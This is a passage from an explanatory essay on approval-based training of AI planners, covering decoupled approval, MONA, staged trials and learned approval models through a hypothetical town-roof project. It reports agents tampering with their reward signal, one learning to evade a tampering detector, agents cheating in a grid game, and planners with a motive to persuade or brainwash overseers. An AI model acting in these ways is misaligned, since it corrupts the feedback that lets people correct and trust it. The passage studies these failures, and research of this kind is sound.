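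Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent's rating was recorded as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An agent with standard training tampered in 78% of episodes and collected few apples. Rating each action by its long-term value, without decoupling, reduced tampering to 26% or 18% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. Decoupling reduced it further, to 12% or 6%. An agent trained on ratings it couldn't alter also moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, so some of the remaining cases were probably accidents. Penalizing detected tampering didn't work, because the agent learned to evade the detector.

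The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, whichever action is being rated. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for persuasion, since a planner that convinces residents that weather is dangerous raises the rating of roofs but not of ring roads. The method also assumes that the approval is accurate before any tampering. In the experiments, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, but nobody has the true rewards for life under a roof.

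MONA also optimizes single steps for far-sighted approval, but it doesn't require a second action. The loan experiment with the fixed copy used an approach related to decoupling. The approach failed, which shows that separating a system from its own later decisions isn't enough if the system can still influence whatever produces the rating.

### Trying a small version first

A small trial can give people experience of an unprecedented outcome, as Stockholm's did for its congestion charge. It also greatly reduces how much the overseer has to predict. Suppose a full roof would be worth 10 to the town if residents came to like it and −20 if they didn't, and a trial that reliably shows whether they would costs 1. Without a trial, the town should build only if the chance of success is above two thirds. If a trial is available, the town should run it whenever that chance is between 10% and 95%,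 so the council can be right to approve the trial even when it is very unsure about the roof.

A few hundred witnesses would be enough. If 200 residents lived under a roof over a few streets and 45% approved, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, small enough to detect that the January survey was 20 points too high. Whether their answers apply to the full roof is harder to establish and depends on three conditions.

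The town has to be able to undo the trial. Farquhar and colleagues' related rule for MONA is that each step should be safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself. The town can take down a canopy over one street in a week, at least until shops and restaurants have moved there because of it. Releasing a plant that spreads by itself fails this condition, however small the first release is.

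The effects of the small version also have to resemble those of the large one. People who live under a covered street can walk around the corner into the snow, so the town learns from a trial about warm pavements but little about never having weather. Suppose the full roof has a 40% chance of success. A reliable trial is then worth 3 to the town on average. But if residents would enjoy the small version in half of the cases where they would dislike the full roof, a town that always follows the trial's result loses 3 on average. The same problem applies to AI companions. Someone who tries one while their friends still talk to each other learns little about a society in which most people confide in chatbots.

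Finally, the trial shouldn't transform the people who judge it. A drug that made everyone who took it content would pass any trial, even if its effects wore off within a week and a small group reacted just as a whole population would. Letting people outside the trial decide helps only partly, because, like Paul's would-be vampire, they would hear enthusiastic reports from friends who have already changed. A year's trial of the roof with adults might be acceptable, but raising children under it would not be.

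MONA's restriction on rewarding outcomes still applies if the planner designs the trial. The council can use the result to decide on the next step, but rewarding the planner for a good result during training would give it a reason to choose the sunniest street and the most agreeable residents.

### Can such systems compete?

One objection to approving each step is that it leaves the hardest part, evaluating the steps, to the overseer. Someone training a Go program by approval has to know how good each move is, whereas training it by results only requires knowing who won. Christiano accepts that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. But he thinks users can keep up if they have AI assistants, delegate to people they trust, and take days to evaluate a decision that a system made in seconds.

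This reply is reasonable where checking a plan is easier than making one and the assistants are reliable. It is weaker when a plan is based on ideas the overseer doesn't understand, because a prediction of the overseer's opinion then contains no useful judgment of the plan.

The objection is also weaker for distant, unprecedented outcomes than for games. A Go program can play millions of games and learn from each result, but nobody can build a million roofs and wait forty years to see whether residents like them. With either method, somebody has to predict the long-term effects, so relying on the overseer's predictions gives up less than it would in Go.

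Critics also doubt that short-sighted training makes a system safer. Before approving a planner's first step, an overseer may have to imagine the rest of the plan, including a campaign to persuade residents, and the imagined campaign could persuade the overseer too. The training also doesn't ensure that the system thinks only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that a system won't use them. Defenders reply that small mistakes in approving actions are less likely to cause a catastrophe than small mistakes in a reward for outcomes, because a person who foresees that an action will be disastrous will usually reject it.

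### Predicting approval without exploiting it

No council can rate every action a planner considers, so a learned model has to predict most of the ratings. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that a system trained this way may find actions whose descriptions alone distort a reader's judgment. Christiano notes that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

One version of the idea may appeal even to people who doubt the training methods Christiano proposed. A planner that seeks high ratings next year has a reason to brainwash the council in the meantime, but one that chooses plans by predicting what today's council would think of them should reject brainwashing, because today's council doesn't want it. People sometimes behave like this. A student who admires a strict teacher may refuse to cheat on an exam because the teacher would disapprove of cheating, even if she is sure the teacher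 would never find out and would praise her for the result.

The student could be wrong about the teacher, though, and a planner's model of the council could be wrong too. If the model overrates a plan, the planner will choose it, and no later rating will correct the mistake unless somebody asks the real council. This also supports Christiano's advice to consult the overseer even when the answer seems clear.

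Heath tested learned approval in the grid game by replacing the perfect approval signal with simple models that estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended play or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath also ran most settings only once. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

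A model of the council's approval could at least learn from relevant records. Councils have accepted and rejected many first steps, such as canopies, street closures and feasibility studies, although none of these led to a roof over a whole town.
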